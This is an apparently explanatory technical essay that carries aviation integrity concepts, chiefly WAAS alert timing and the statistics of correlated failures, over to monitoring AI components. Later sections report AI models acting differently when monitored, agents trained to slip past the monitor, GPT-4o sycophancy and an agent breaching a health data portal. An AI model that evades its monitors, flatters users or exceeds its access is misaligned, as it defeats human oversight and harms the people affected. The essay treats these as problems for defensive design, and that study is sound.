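| Approach with vertical guidance, less demanding category | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, more demanding category | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds |
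| Precision approach down to 200 feet | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds |

WAAS broadcasts the same alarms to every aircraft, so it has to meet the strictest time limit that applies to any of them. In 1999, the FAA allowed 8 seconds for an alarm to reach a cruising aircraft's antenna, but said the shorter limit for precision approaches took precedence.

The choice of 6 seconds is partly historical. According to the *Performance Standard*, the monitors of early instrument landing systems used vacuum tubes and struggled to respond faster. When a channel failed, the equipment could steer the aircraft hard off course, and the pilot had to counteract this until the system shut down or the autopilot was off. Later systems cut the delay to about 2 seconds. The FAA considers 6.2 seconds safe for WAAS because its receivers smooth their measurements over 100 seconds, so an error appears as a steady offset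 and doesn't cause a sudden swerve. The old monitors and the smoothing don't affect how quickly an AI component can do harm, so there is no reason to copy the number.

### What the pilot can still do

After WAAS marks a satellite as unusable, the receiver drops it and recalculates the position and protection levels. If the protection levels are still within their limits, the approach continues and the pilot does not have to act. If the horizontal protection level exceeds its limit on final approach, the receiver shows a warning and either stops its guidance or continues with lateral guidance only. The pilot can then break off the approach and climb away.

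Breaking off the approach is a good fallback because engineers checked that it works even when the aircraft starts from the wrong place. ICAO's *Amendment No. 85 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2010) describes an assessment of the worst effects of an undetected vertical error of 35 m, which found that the aircraft would still clear obstacles both on the approach and while climbing away. The assessment relied on the pilot using a barometric altimeter, which measures height by air pressure independently of GPS, to know when to decide whether to land.

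The assessment covered only obstacles, and only errors that act like a constant offset. For the landing itself, ICAO says the main protection is that the pilot can intervene once the runway is in sight. An aircraft descending at 3 degrees and 140 knots loses about 23 m (74 feet) of height in 6 seconds. If an error became dangerous at 200 feet, the alert could arrive at 126 feet, when the pilot should already be steering by sight. Without the altimeter and the view of the runway, a 6-second delay would be much harder to justify.

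### A rule for AI components

For an AI component, the corresponding rule is

*D* + *C* + *R* < *H*

*D* is the time needed to detect the error, *C* the time to communicate the alert, and *R* the time until the fallback takes effect. *H* is the time from when the error becomes dangerous until the harm becomes irreversible. The time to alert, *D* + *C*, can therefore be at most *H* − *R*.

Suppose a delivery vehicle's camera network has to report every obstacle within 50 m. If it misses one, the time to alert is measured from when the obstacle comes within that distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the vehicle needs 16 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². The harm becomes irreversible once the obstacle is closer than 16 m, because even full braking can't prevent a collision. The vehicle covers the first 34 m in 2.4 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, 2.1 seconds remain to detect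 the miss and send the alert.

The result depends heavily on the speed and on who responds. The last column uses the three seconds that Pai allowed for a pilot to react:

| Speed | Time to alert with automatic braking | Time to alert with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 s | 2.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.1 s | None |
| 70 km/h | 0.7 s | None |
| 90 km/h | None | None |

At 90 km/h, the vehicle needs 52 m to stop, so even an instant alert would be too late. The operator would have to lower the speed or use a sensor with a longer range. At 50 km/h, a monitor with a time to alert of 2 seconds is adequate if it controls the brakes, but too slow if it sounds a buzzer for a driver who needs 3 seconds to react.

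### Holding actions until a monitor has checked them

Some actions take effect immediately. When an agent emails one patient's diagnosis to another, *H* is zero, so a monitor that checks the email after it is sent can't satisfy the rule. An alert may help the clinic apologize or prevent the next mistake, but it can't undo the disclosure. The system therefore has to hold the email until a monitor has checked it. If the monitor crashes or does not answer, the email must stay on hold, because otherwise emails would go out unchecked whenever the monitor failed.

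WAAS uses both methods. Its safety processor checks the corrections and bounds before the uplink stations send them. But WAAS can't hold back the GPS signals, which go straight from the satellites to the aircraft, and it can't recall messages it has already sent. It depends on the 6-second alert for errors in those signals and messages.

Holding every action for a check can slow an agent down. If a check takes 2 seconds and a task has 200 steps, the checks add almost 7 minutes. If only five of the steps are irreversible, holding just those adds 10 seconds. The system's safety then depends on classifying the steps correctly. For example, deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but the agent may have deleted the backup ten steps earlier.

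Developers can also make *H* longer by delaying the effect of an action. Suppose a shop keeps its agent's refunds in a queue for an hour before paying them. If a monitor runs every 5 minutes, its message takes 1 minute and a clerk cancels the payment within 20 minutes, the whole process takes at most 26 minutes. At night, when the next clerk may not arrive for eight hours, the same queue would fail the rule, so the shop would have to hold suspicious refunds until morning.

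### Monitoring on several time scales

A single check can't catch every kind of failure. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose monitors that cover the present moment, the recent past and the near future, along with offline analysis of long-term drift. They argue that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, because it has no single point of failure. A persistent error is more dangerous because other parts have time to fail too. This argument does not cover an agent whose first wrong action is irreversible.

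| Time scale | Failures the monitor can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | A value outside the permitted range, an unusable image | A wrong answer that looks plausible |
| Recent window | A frozen image, oscillating outputs, a run of errors | A decline so slow that the window's average moves with it |
| Near future | A trend that will soon cross a limit | A sudden jump |
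| Weeks or months | New kinds of input, a gradual rise in the error rate | Any single error in time to prevent harm |

Kaakai and Raffi report results only for the first of these. Their monitor checked photographs of welds at a Renault factory for blur and for too much or too little light, because the network that judged the welds did poorly on such images. In an independent test on 11,000 images, it flagged 90% to 100% of the bad ones, depending on the image defect. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. The test did not measure whether the monitor caught wrong verdicts on welds. Even for bad photographs, its highest miss rate, 10%, is far above the 1 in 10,000 that a strict risk budget can require.

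Long-term monitoring is slow because it has to collect enough errors to show that the error rate has changed. If a component's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, reviewers need to check about 900 outputs before the increase typically reaches three standard deviations. If the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, they need to check about 90,000, which takes three months at 1,000 outputs a day.

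In August 2025, Anthropic had trouble detecting three intermittent infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers while the service stayed up. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes them. The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic began to deploy a fix on September 4, a month after the bug appeared. The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with how the models selected words.

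Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The overlapping bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports confusing. An uptime monitor would have missed both the stray Thai characters and the misrouted requests. A check on single outputs could have caught the Thai characters, and comparing answer quality between groups of servers over a recent window would have made the misrouted requests easier to find.

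OpenAI found a different problem within days. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so running them more often would not have helped. Users' approval was a poor warning sign because people may like being flattered.

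### Telling the people affected

A WAAS alarm reaches the people at risk as soon as the system broadcasts it. With most AI services, fixing the fault and telling those affected are separate steps. Restoring an older model protects future users, but a programmer who accepted faulty code last week still has it. A specification therefore needs one limit on the time to alert, which is meant to prevent harm, and another on the time to notify people who may already have relied on a bad output. To meet the second limit, the developer has to record which outputs came from the faulty version and who received them.

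The difference matters most when an agent harms someone who is not its user. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay can include the time the developer takes to notice the breach and the time it then takes to report it. Better monitoring shortens only the first, so the specification should also state who must report an incident, to whom, and within how many hours of detection.

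### When the fallback causes the harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started the fallback for side impacts, which was to pull over. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

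Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in its lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and the software had no correct position for the pedestrian. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their response to such crashes. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

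A fallback needs its own list of hazards, its own operating conditions and a share of the permitted risk. Suppose a monitor triggers the fallback once in 1,000 uses, mostly by mistake, and the fallback injures someone once in 10,000 activations. The fallback alone then causes an injury once in 10 million uses, the same rate at which the FAA permits unannounced dangerous errors in WAAS approaches.

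The safety argument also has to cover the state the system is in when the fallback begins. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may already have deleted a record from the old one without writing it to the new one. A safer fallback would be to finish or undo the current record's move, confirm that the record exists in one of the databases, and then stop.

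## Building a monitor that does not fail together with the component

An alert or a fallback can help only if the monitor notices the error. For a component with a monitor, the integrity risk is therefore a product of two probabilities:

integrity risk = P(dangerous error) × P(missed detection, given a dangerous error)

The earlier calculation of how often a monitor may miss an error used the same equation. Developers can test the equation's two factors separately, which takes far fewer cases than testing their product directly.

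The equation holds for any component and any monitor, because it is the definition of a conditional probability. People go wrong when they estimate the second factor, which has to be the monitor's miss rate for the errors this component actually makes, on the inputs that cause them. A monitor may catch 99.99% of the errors that testers insert and still miss most of the component's own, if the monitor and the component tend to fail on the same inputs.

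### What WAAS stations know that a satellite can't change

A faulty satellite clock changes the distance that a WAAS reference station measures, but it doesn't affect the surveyed position of the station's antenna, so that position remains a reliable reference. The stations also observe each satellite from different directions, so an orbit error that has little effect on the distance to one station has a larger effect at another.

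Faults in the stations themselves need a different protection. A receiver can lock on to a signal incorrectly, or its software can contain an error. The FAA had to accept the level of software assurance available in receivers on the market, so Walter and colleagues list faults in that software as a threat that the rest of WAAS has to detect. It can do so because each station has parallel sets of equipment, and a receiver that fails alone will produce measurements that differ from those of the others.

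WAAS also monitors a component that is already very reliable. GPS has historically had three major faults a year, or one new fault per 70,000 periods of 150 seconds. If the FAA's entire risk allowance of 1 in 10 million per approach were available for these faults, WAAS could miss about 1 in 140 of them. (The real requirement is stricter, because a missed fault would also affect later approaches and the allowance must cover other threats.) If a learned component makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 uses, its monitor can miss only 1 in 10,000 of those errors to meet the same limit, a miss rate about 70 times lower.

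### Failures that WAAS stations share

If a satellite distorts the shape of its signal, every receiver measures a slightly wrong distance, and the size of the error depends on the receiver's bandwidth and on how it times the signal. Receivers of the same design all make the same error, so comparing them would not reveal it, even with more stations. WAAS would treat the common error as a clock error and correct for it, but the correction would be wrong for an aircraft whose receiver has a different design.

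Antennas a few meters apart share their surroundings too. Reflections from a nearby building can affect several antennas at one station, last for 10 minutes or more, and recur daily as the satellites repeat their paths. An error in the assumed delay of the lower atmosphere affects every receiver at a station, for every satellite it observes. Slow changes can be hard to recognize even with perfect receivers; for example, a gradual shift in the electronics that handle the two GPS frequencies looks much like a gradual change in the ionosphere.

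The WAAS designers could not eliminate such failures, so the broadcast bounds' margin for undetectable faults has to cover them too. Walter and colleagues contrast this with ordinary GPS correction services, which presume that nothing is wrong unless a consistency check fails. The same distinction applies to AI monitors. If there is no alarm, any error is probably smaller than the monitor can detect, and the specification has to include the size of the smallest detectable error.

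### Applying the scheme to software

Rife, Huang and Guyer (2019), in *Applying Sensor Integrity Concepts to Detect Intermittent Bugs in Aviation Software*, applied the product equation to bugs in an autopilot. They proposed testing the main autopilot less than exhaustively, monitoring it for bugs in flight, and switching to a small, exhaustively verified backup program when the monitor raises an alarm.

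Their fault tree allows a 1 in 10,000 probability that a dangerous bug survives testing and a 1 in 100,000 probability that the monitor misses it, which multiply to 1 in a billion. They leave the unit of time open because the concept is at an early stage. Software crashes have their own branch with a much smaller probability, because a crash is easy to detect. The monitor must handle the harder case, in which the program keeps running with wrong values.

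To find out whether a monitor could detect real bugs, they used Ardupilot, an open-source autopilot with a public record of past bugs. They put three of these bugs back into the code:

| Bug | Median detection, 25 sensor and actuator variables | Best detection, 10 random variables |
|---|---|---|
| Commands too much pitch when the aircraft stalls in a turn | 65% | 35% |
| Flies away when it should circle | 55% | 58% |
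| Fails to level off after a climb | 99% | 98% |

For each bug, they simulated about 20 flights, with at least 3,000 instants per flight that a person had labeled as normal or faulty. They trained a simple machine-learning classifier on half of the flights and had it classify each instant of the rest. They set it to raise alarms on 20% of normal instants, so a monitor that raised alarms at random at the same rate would have flagged 20% of the faulty ones.

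The results show that the variables contain some evidence of each bug, but the monitor is far from meeting the fault tree's requirement. It missed 35%, 45% and 1% of the faulty instants, compared with a target of 1 in 100,000, and an alarm in every fifth normal instant would make the autopilot unusable. The test was also easier than real service, because the classifier had been trained on examples of the same bug. For unknown bugs, Rife and colleagues would train the monitor only on normal operation, using data from tests the software had passed, and have it flag anything unusual. If a bug was active throughout those tests and nobody noticed, the monitor would be trained to treat its effects as normal, so testing and monitoring would both miss it.

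Rife and colleagues also calculated the smallest error that a better monitor could reliably detect. Suppose the monitored quantity varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, and a bug shifts its mean. To keep false alarms at 4 in 10,000, the alarm threshold has to be 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. To miss only 1 bug in 100,000, the shifted mean has to lie another 4.3 standard deviations beyond the threshold. The minimum detectable error is therefore about 8 standard deviations, and the autopilot has to fly safely with any smaller error. They consider this a modest burden in return for relaxing the testing requirement from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000. That is true only if the designers can show that the autopilot tolerates such errors, which the study leaves to future work.

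The fault tree sets the probability of a bug in the backup program to zero. That is plausible for a few hundred lines of code that only land the aircraft, but it would not be for a second neural network.

### Why separate development is not enough

A natural way to get an independent monitor is to have another team build it. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this gives less protection than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on input *x*, taken over all the programs that competent teams might write for the task. Two teams work separately, so for any one input their failures are independent. Averaged over all inputs, the probabilities are

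P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two systems fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each system then fails on 1 input in 1,000. They fail together on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million that multiplying their failure rates would give. If one monitors the other, it misses 10% of the other's errors, even though it fails on only 0.1% of all inputs. An input on which the component fails is probably hard, and the monitor does much worse on hard inputs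 than on average.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and most of the others succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. That total was about ten times what their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent.

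Avizienis and other advocates of combining several program versions objected that the students were inexperienced and that the development process lacked the discipline the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures are independent, and had not claimed that extra versions are useless. That reply is fair, and the criticism does not justify multiplying failure rates. Better programmers might write programs that share fewer failures, but anyone who multiplies two failure rates has to show that this happens. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later analyzed the faults and found that some programs failed together because of unrelated mistakes that happened to affect the same difficult inputs. Programs can therefore fail together even when their teams never repeat each other's mistakes.

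Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to systems built by different methods, *A* and *B*:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It can be negative if each method does well where the other does badly, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, radar copes easily with fog, which is hard for a camera, and a camera easily detects a cardboard box, which gives only a weak radar echo. Choosing a monitor whose weaknesses differ from the component's can therefore help more than having two similar teams work separately.

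### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way around the problem in 2012. Their system has a complex channel *A*, whose failure rate testers can measure, and a channel *B* so simple that it may contain no flaw at all. They replace the failure rate of *B* with the probability that it is imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(*A* fails) × P(*B* is imperfect)

If *A* fails in 1 of 10,000 uses and experts are 99.9% sure that *B* is perfect, the probability that both fail on the same use is at most 1 in 10 million. Multiplying the two probabilities doesn't require assuming that the channels fail independently. *B* either has a flaw or does not, regardless of the input, so hard inputs can't make a flaw more likely. The limit also covers the worst case, in which a flawed *B* fails every time *A* does.

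The argument needs a monitor that someone can prove correct or test exhaustively, such as a rule that a refund may not exceed the value of the order. Nobody could claim a 99.9% chance that a neural network never errs. Even with a simple rule, doubts about channels *A* and *B* may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what the system should do, *A* may fail more often than they think, and the proof for *B* may cover the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for such linked doubts.

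If *B* has a flaw, every user could face *A*'s failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for as long as the system runs, even though the inequality gives an overall figure of 1 in 10 million. Such a flaw is as permanent as the WAAS antenna biases, which the panel refused to average over. A cautious author would therefore state *A*'s failure rate and the probability that *B* has a flaw separately, as well as their product.

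### Language models that check language models

According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it is typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another. Several studies have found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so they are not fully independent channels.

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture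 had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when the company and architecture differed.

These percentages describe which error two models make, and not how often both are wrong. A monitor that answers the question itself and compares the results misses an error only if both things happen:

P(missed detection) = P(monitor wrong, given component wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

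If the monitor is wrong on 40% of the questions that the component gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the monitor misses 24% of the component's errors. That is 2,400 times the rate permitted by a risk budget of 1 missed error in 10,000.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with an adjustment for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. The measure that they built on is

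κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 94%, κ is 0.67. Each is then wrong on 10% of questions and both are wrong on 7%, so when one model is wrong, the other has a 70% chance of being wrong too. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

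They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An operator who relied on that judge would have picked the less accurate component. Kim and colleagues saw similar inflation and advise calibrating each pair of model and judge against answers known to be correct.

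Adding more models does not necessarily prevent shared failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison is weak evidence of shared errors, since poor models can outvote a good one even if their errors are unrelated. Stronger evidence comes from the questions the best model got wrong, which were 9.5% of the total. The other 14 models all erred on 17% of these, or 1.6% of all questions.

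Part of the cause is shared difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee described it. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), three language models wrote programs to solve planning and scheduling puzzles. All three models failed on four of the problems, each of which had at least 100 wrong results. The researchers blame the problem statements, which had flaws such as an ambiguous output format or a long list of constraints. In 38% of the failures they audited, the main cause was that the program left out a constraint, so the solver correctly reported an optimal solution to the wrong problem. No later check in the system could reveal this error.

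Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But whatever the cause, a monitor can't flag an error that it also makes.

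### Repeating the check

Developers sometimes run a checking model several times, or chain several checkers, and multiply the miss rates to estimate how often a wrong output passes every check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models why this fails. Each wrong output has its own probability α of passing a check. If the checks are alike, the probability that a wrong output passes *k* of them is the average of α^*k*. This can be far larger than the *k*th power of the average α, which is the result of multiplying the miss rates.

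Suppose 10% of wrong outputs pass a single check. If α, the chance of passing a check, is 10% for every wrong output, five checks let through 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of wrong outputs always pass and the other 95% each have about a 5% chance of passing. A single check still lets through about 10%, so testing one check can't distinguish the two cases. But in the second case, five or even fifty checks still let through about 5%.

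The outputs that always pass are errors that the component tends to make and the checker tends to accept. Testers can find them only among the component's own errors. A test set of invented errors, or errors from another model, may include none of them and so make the checker seem better than it is. The Ardupilot bugs were a good choice by this standard, because they had already escaped that program's own testing. Developers also have to measure the miss rate again when they upgrade the component, because a stronger model tends to make errors that are harder to detect.

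### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks the component's input. An *out-of-distribution detector* raises an alarm when an input differs from the component's training examples. It can catch errors on unusual inputs without a correct answer to compare against, but it can't catch errors on inputs that look ordinary. If 30% of dangerous errors occur on ordinary-looking inputs, even a perfect detector misses that 30%.

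Learned detectors can also be wrong about what is unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that several kinds of generative model, after training on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. A detector that relies on the component's own confidence or internal features has a further weakness, because it can't detect anything that doesn't affect those signals. The safety cage in VAIPOSA relied partly on such a signal, the camera engine's estimate of its own uncertainty.

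Kaakai and Raffi make it a design principle that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the component. Their weld monitor used fixed rules for brightness and blur. They altered test images step by step and set the limits where the network's performance dropped sharply. Nothing in the rules was learned from the weld labels, so a mislabeled weld can't cause errors in both the network and the monitor. However, the monitor uses the same camera as the network, and it would accept a sharp, well-lit photograph of the wrong side of a weld.

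### The freight-train detector

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, show how much assuming independence can contribute to a safety claim. They designed a camera system for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three modules work in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear.

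Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or degraded image occurs twice a day. They compare the result with a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour:

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 in 1,000 |
| One module, independent channels | 0.16% | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Three modules, all independent | 4.1 in 1 billion | 3.4 in 10 billion |
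| Three modules, if 1 obstacle in 10,000 defeats every channel | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 in 1 million |

The first and last rows are not in the assessment but follow from the same formula. For one module, the assessment gives 6 in 100,000 per hour, but its inputs yield the higher figure in the table. Independence among the six channels reduces the rate by a factor of almost ten million, from 33,000 times the limit to about 1/300 of it. If one obstacle in 10,000 defeats all six channels, perhaps because it is gray on gray gravel at dusk, the rate is 83 times the limit.

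One proposed test of independence compares the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. Software identifies these pixels in each image, and a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. But two working channels should both respond to the pixels that show the obstacle, so they may well fail the test. And channels that rely on different pixels can still miss the same dark object. Counting joint misses directly estimates the quantity that matters, which is how often both channels miss an obstacle.

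Weather is the one common cause of failure that Gleirscher and colleagues accept as unavoidable. They expect at least one channel to recognize dense fog or a sandstorm from shapeless or noisy images and stop the train. Light fog is a harder problem because it can hide a distant obstacle while leaving the nearby track clear. They note that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would reduce the risk further. These sensors would make the channels more independent than additional cameras would. The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts arguments from redundancy only for random hardware faults, so the team would seek certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

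### Components that react to being monitored

A GPS satellite transmits the same signal whether or not a station is receiving it, so WAAS never has to deal with a component whose behavior depends on the monitor. Developers of AI agents may have to. AISI tests advanced models before their release to see how easily a monitor can catch them doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

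Such a dependence makes both factors of the product equation unreliable. If an agent behaves better under test than in service, the measured probability of a dangerous error is too low. If it behaves better when monitored, an operator who switches off the monitor for routine tasks loses that better behavior as well as the detections. The second factor, the monitor's miss rate, is even less reliable. Suppose a monitor catches every error except one kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the errors in testing. If that kind makes up half of the errors in service, the miss rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, and the integrity risk rises by a factor of 5,000 even if the total number of errors stays the same.

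If developers reward an agent during training for outputs that pass a monitor, the training removes the errors that the monitor catches and leaves those it misses, even if the agent has no intention of evading the monitor. Developers should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only in testing and service.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate for any particular system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Until that changes, a specification should treat an agent that may react to its monitor much like an attacker. It should assign a miss rate of 1 to any check whose result the agent can influence, such as a review of the agent's own account of its work. The remaining checks must meet the requirement on their own.

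### Choosing checks with different weaknesses

For the agent that issues refunds, a designer could combine several checks:

| Check | What it relies on | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model rereads the conversation | The customer's messages | A misreading that both models share, or a message that manipulates both |
| A language model compares the refund with the order, without the conversation | The shop's records | A wrong record, or a claim that fits the order but is false |
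| A fixed rule that the refund may not exceed the order's value | The order's value in the records | A wrong record, or a refund to a customer who is owed nothing |
| A daily limit on all refunds | The payment ledger | Any error below the limit |

The first and second checks both use a language model, but the second is better separated from the agent because manipulative messages never reach it. The fixed rule is simple enough for Littlewood and Rushby's argument to apply. Its protection depends on the agent having no permission to edit the order records, since the agent could otherwise change the value the rule reads.

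Physical checks can also catch errors in a measured quantity. A vehicle traveling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, so with camera frames that far apart, its distance to a parked car ahead should shrink by 1.4 m per frame. Wheel sensors measure the speed without using the camera. If the network's distances shrink by 1.7 m per frame, they are about 20% too large. This check can't reveal a constant error, such as placing every obstacle 5 m too far away, so either the alert limit would have to allow for that error or another sensor would have to rule it out.

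Limits on what the component may do are useful when no check is good enough. They reduce the first factor, because an error that can't cause serious harm is no longer dangerous. If the shop considers a loss of more than $500 dangerous, the payment system could refuse refunds over $200 and allow each customer at most two a day. Mistakes about a single customer could then cost at most $400 a day. The agent could still make the same $200 mistake with a thousand customers, so the shop would also need the daily limit on all refunds.

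## Setting availability and continuity

A monitor that raised an alarm on every output would never miss a dangerous error, but it would make the component unusable. Engineers writing a specification therefore set the integrity requirement first and then work out how much of the time the system can meet it. If that is too little, the operator can pay for a better component or monitor, or give the component an easier task. Relaxing the integrity requirement would raise the availability figure without making the component any more fit for use.

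### What stricter integrity costs

In the earlier example with eight satellites, the protection level was 33.3 m for a risk of 1 in 10 million. For a risk of 1 in a billion, it would be 38.2 m. A pilot could still fly an approach with a 50 m alert limit, but not one that descends to 200 feet, where the limit is 35 m.

A more sensitive monitor also costs availability. Suppose a monitor's reading varies normally with a standard deviation of 1 when all is well, and a dangerous error shifts it by 6:

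| Alarm threshold | False alarms on good outputs | Missed dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1 in 107 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 2,150 | 1 in 160 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 147,000 | 1 in 15 |

Changing the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. To reduce both, the designer needs better information about which outputs are bad.

In early 2013, the 200-foot approach service of WAAS was available as little as 97% of the time just off the California coast, because the broadcast bounds always allowed for disturbances that occur only in storms. The engineers later split their table of worst errors into quiet-day and disturbed-day parts and added a detector for moderate storms. WAAS now uses the smaller quiet-day values until that detector trips, which has increased availability.

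### The storm of May 2024

On May 10, 2024, a geomagnetic storm of the highest class disturbed the ionosphere over North America. *DR 158*, an FAA technical report (Wanner, 2024), lists 1,921 airports in the continental United States that lost vertical guidance from WAAS. The outages lasted 896 to 938 minutes, or about 15 hours. Another 60 airports in Alaska lost it for 819 to 951 minutes. WAAS also stopped supporting the most precise approaches without vertical guidance, which have a horizontal limit of 40 m. Less demanding horizontal guidance, with limits of 185 m or more, continued throughout.

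WAAS has an extreme storm detector for such events. When the worst disturbance anywhere on the ionospheric grid exceeds a threshold, the detector enters an "onset" state. If it stays in that state for an hour, it trips, and WAAS sets the error bound at every grid point to 45 m for at least eight hours, which makes vertical guidance impossible. After the storm, the bound in the middle of the country returned to 3 m. Protection levels peaked at 212 m in Boston and 288 m in Albuquerque that quarter.

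The FAA's documents give different times for when the detector tripped. Wanner puts the start of the onset state at 20:55 UTC, so the detector would have tripped at 21:55. The FAA's report for the quarter gives 20:55 as the time of the trip. Measurements at Bethel, Alaska, support Wanner, because the main outage there did not begin until 21:25. If WAAS had raised every bound to 45 m at 20:55, Bethel would have lost vertical guidance within about five minutes, the longest interval the rules allow between ionospheric updates.

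On either account, pilots lost service well before the extreme storm detector tripped. The shortest outage in the continental United States on May 10 lasted 269 minutes, up to midnight UTC, so all 1,921 airports had lost vertical guidance by 19:31. The FAA attributes the loss to raised error bounds on the grid. WAAS can raise these bounds one grid point at a time, using a local test of whether the measured delays around the point vary smoothly. If they don't, WAAS sets that point's bound to 45 m until 30 minutes after the disturbance has subsided. The local test's threshold is about a tenth of the detector's, and the test doesn't wait an hour. Local tests therefore probably caused the initial loss, and the detector then prolonged it.

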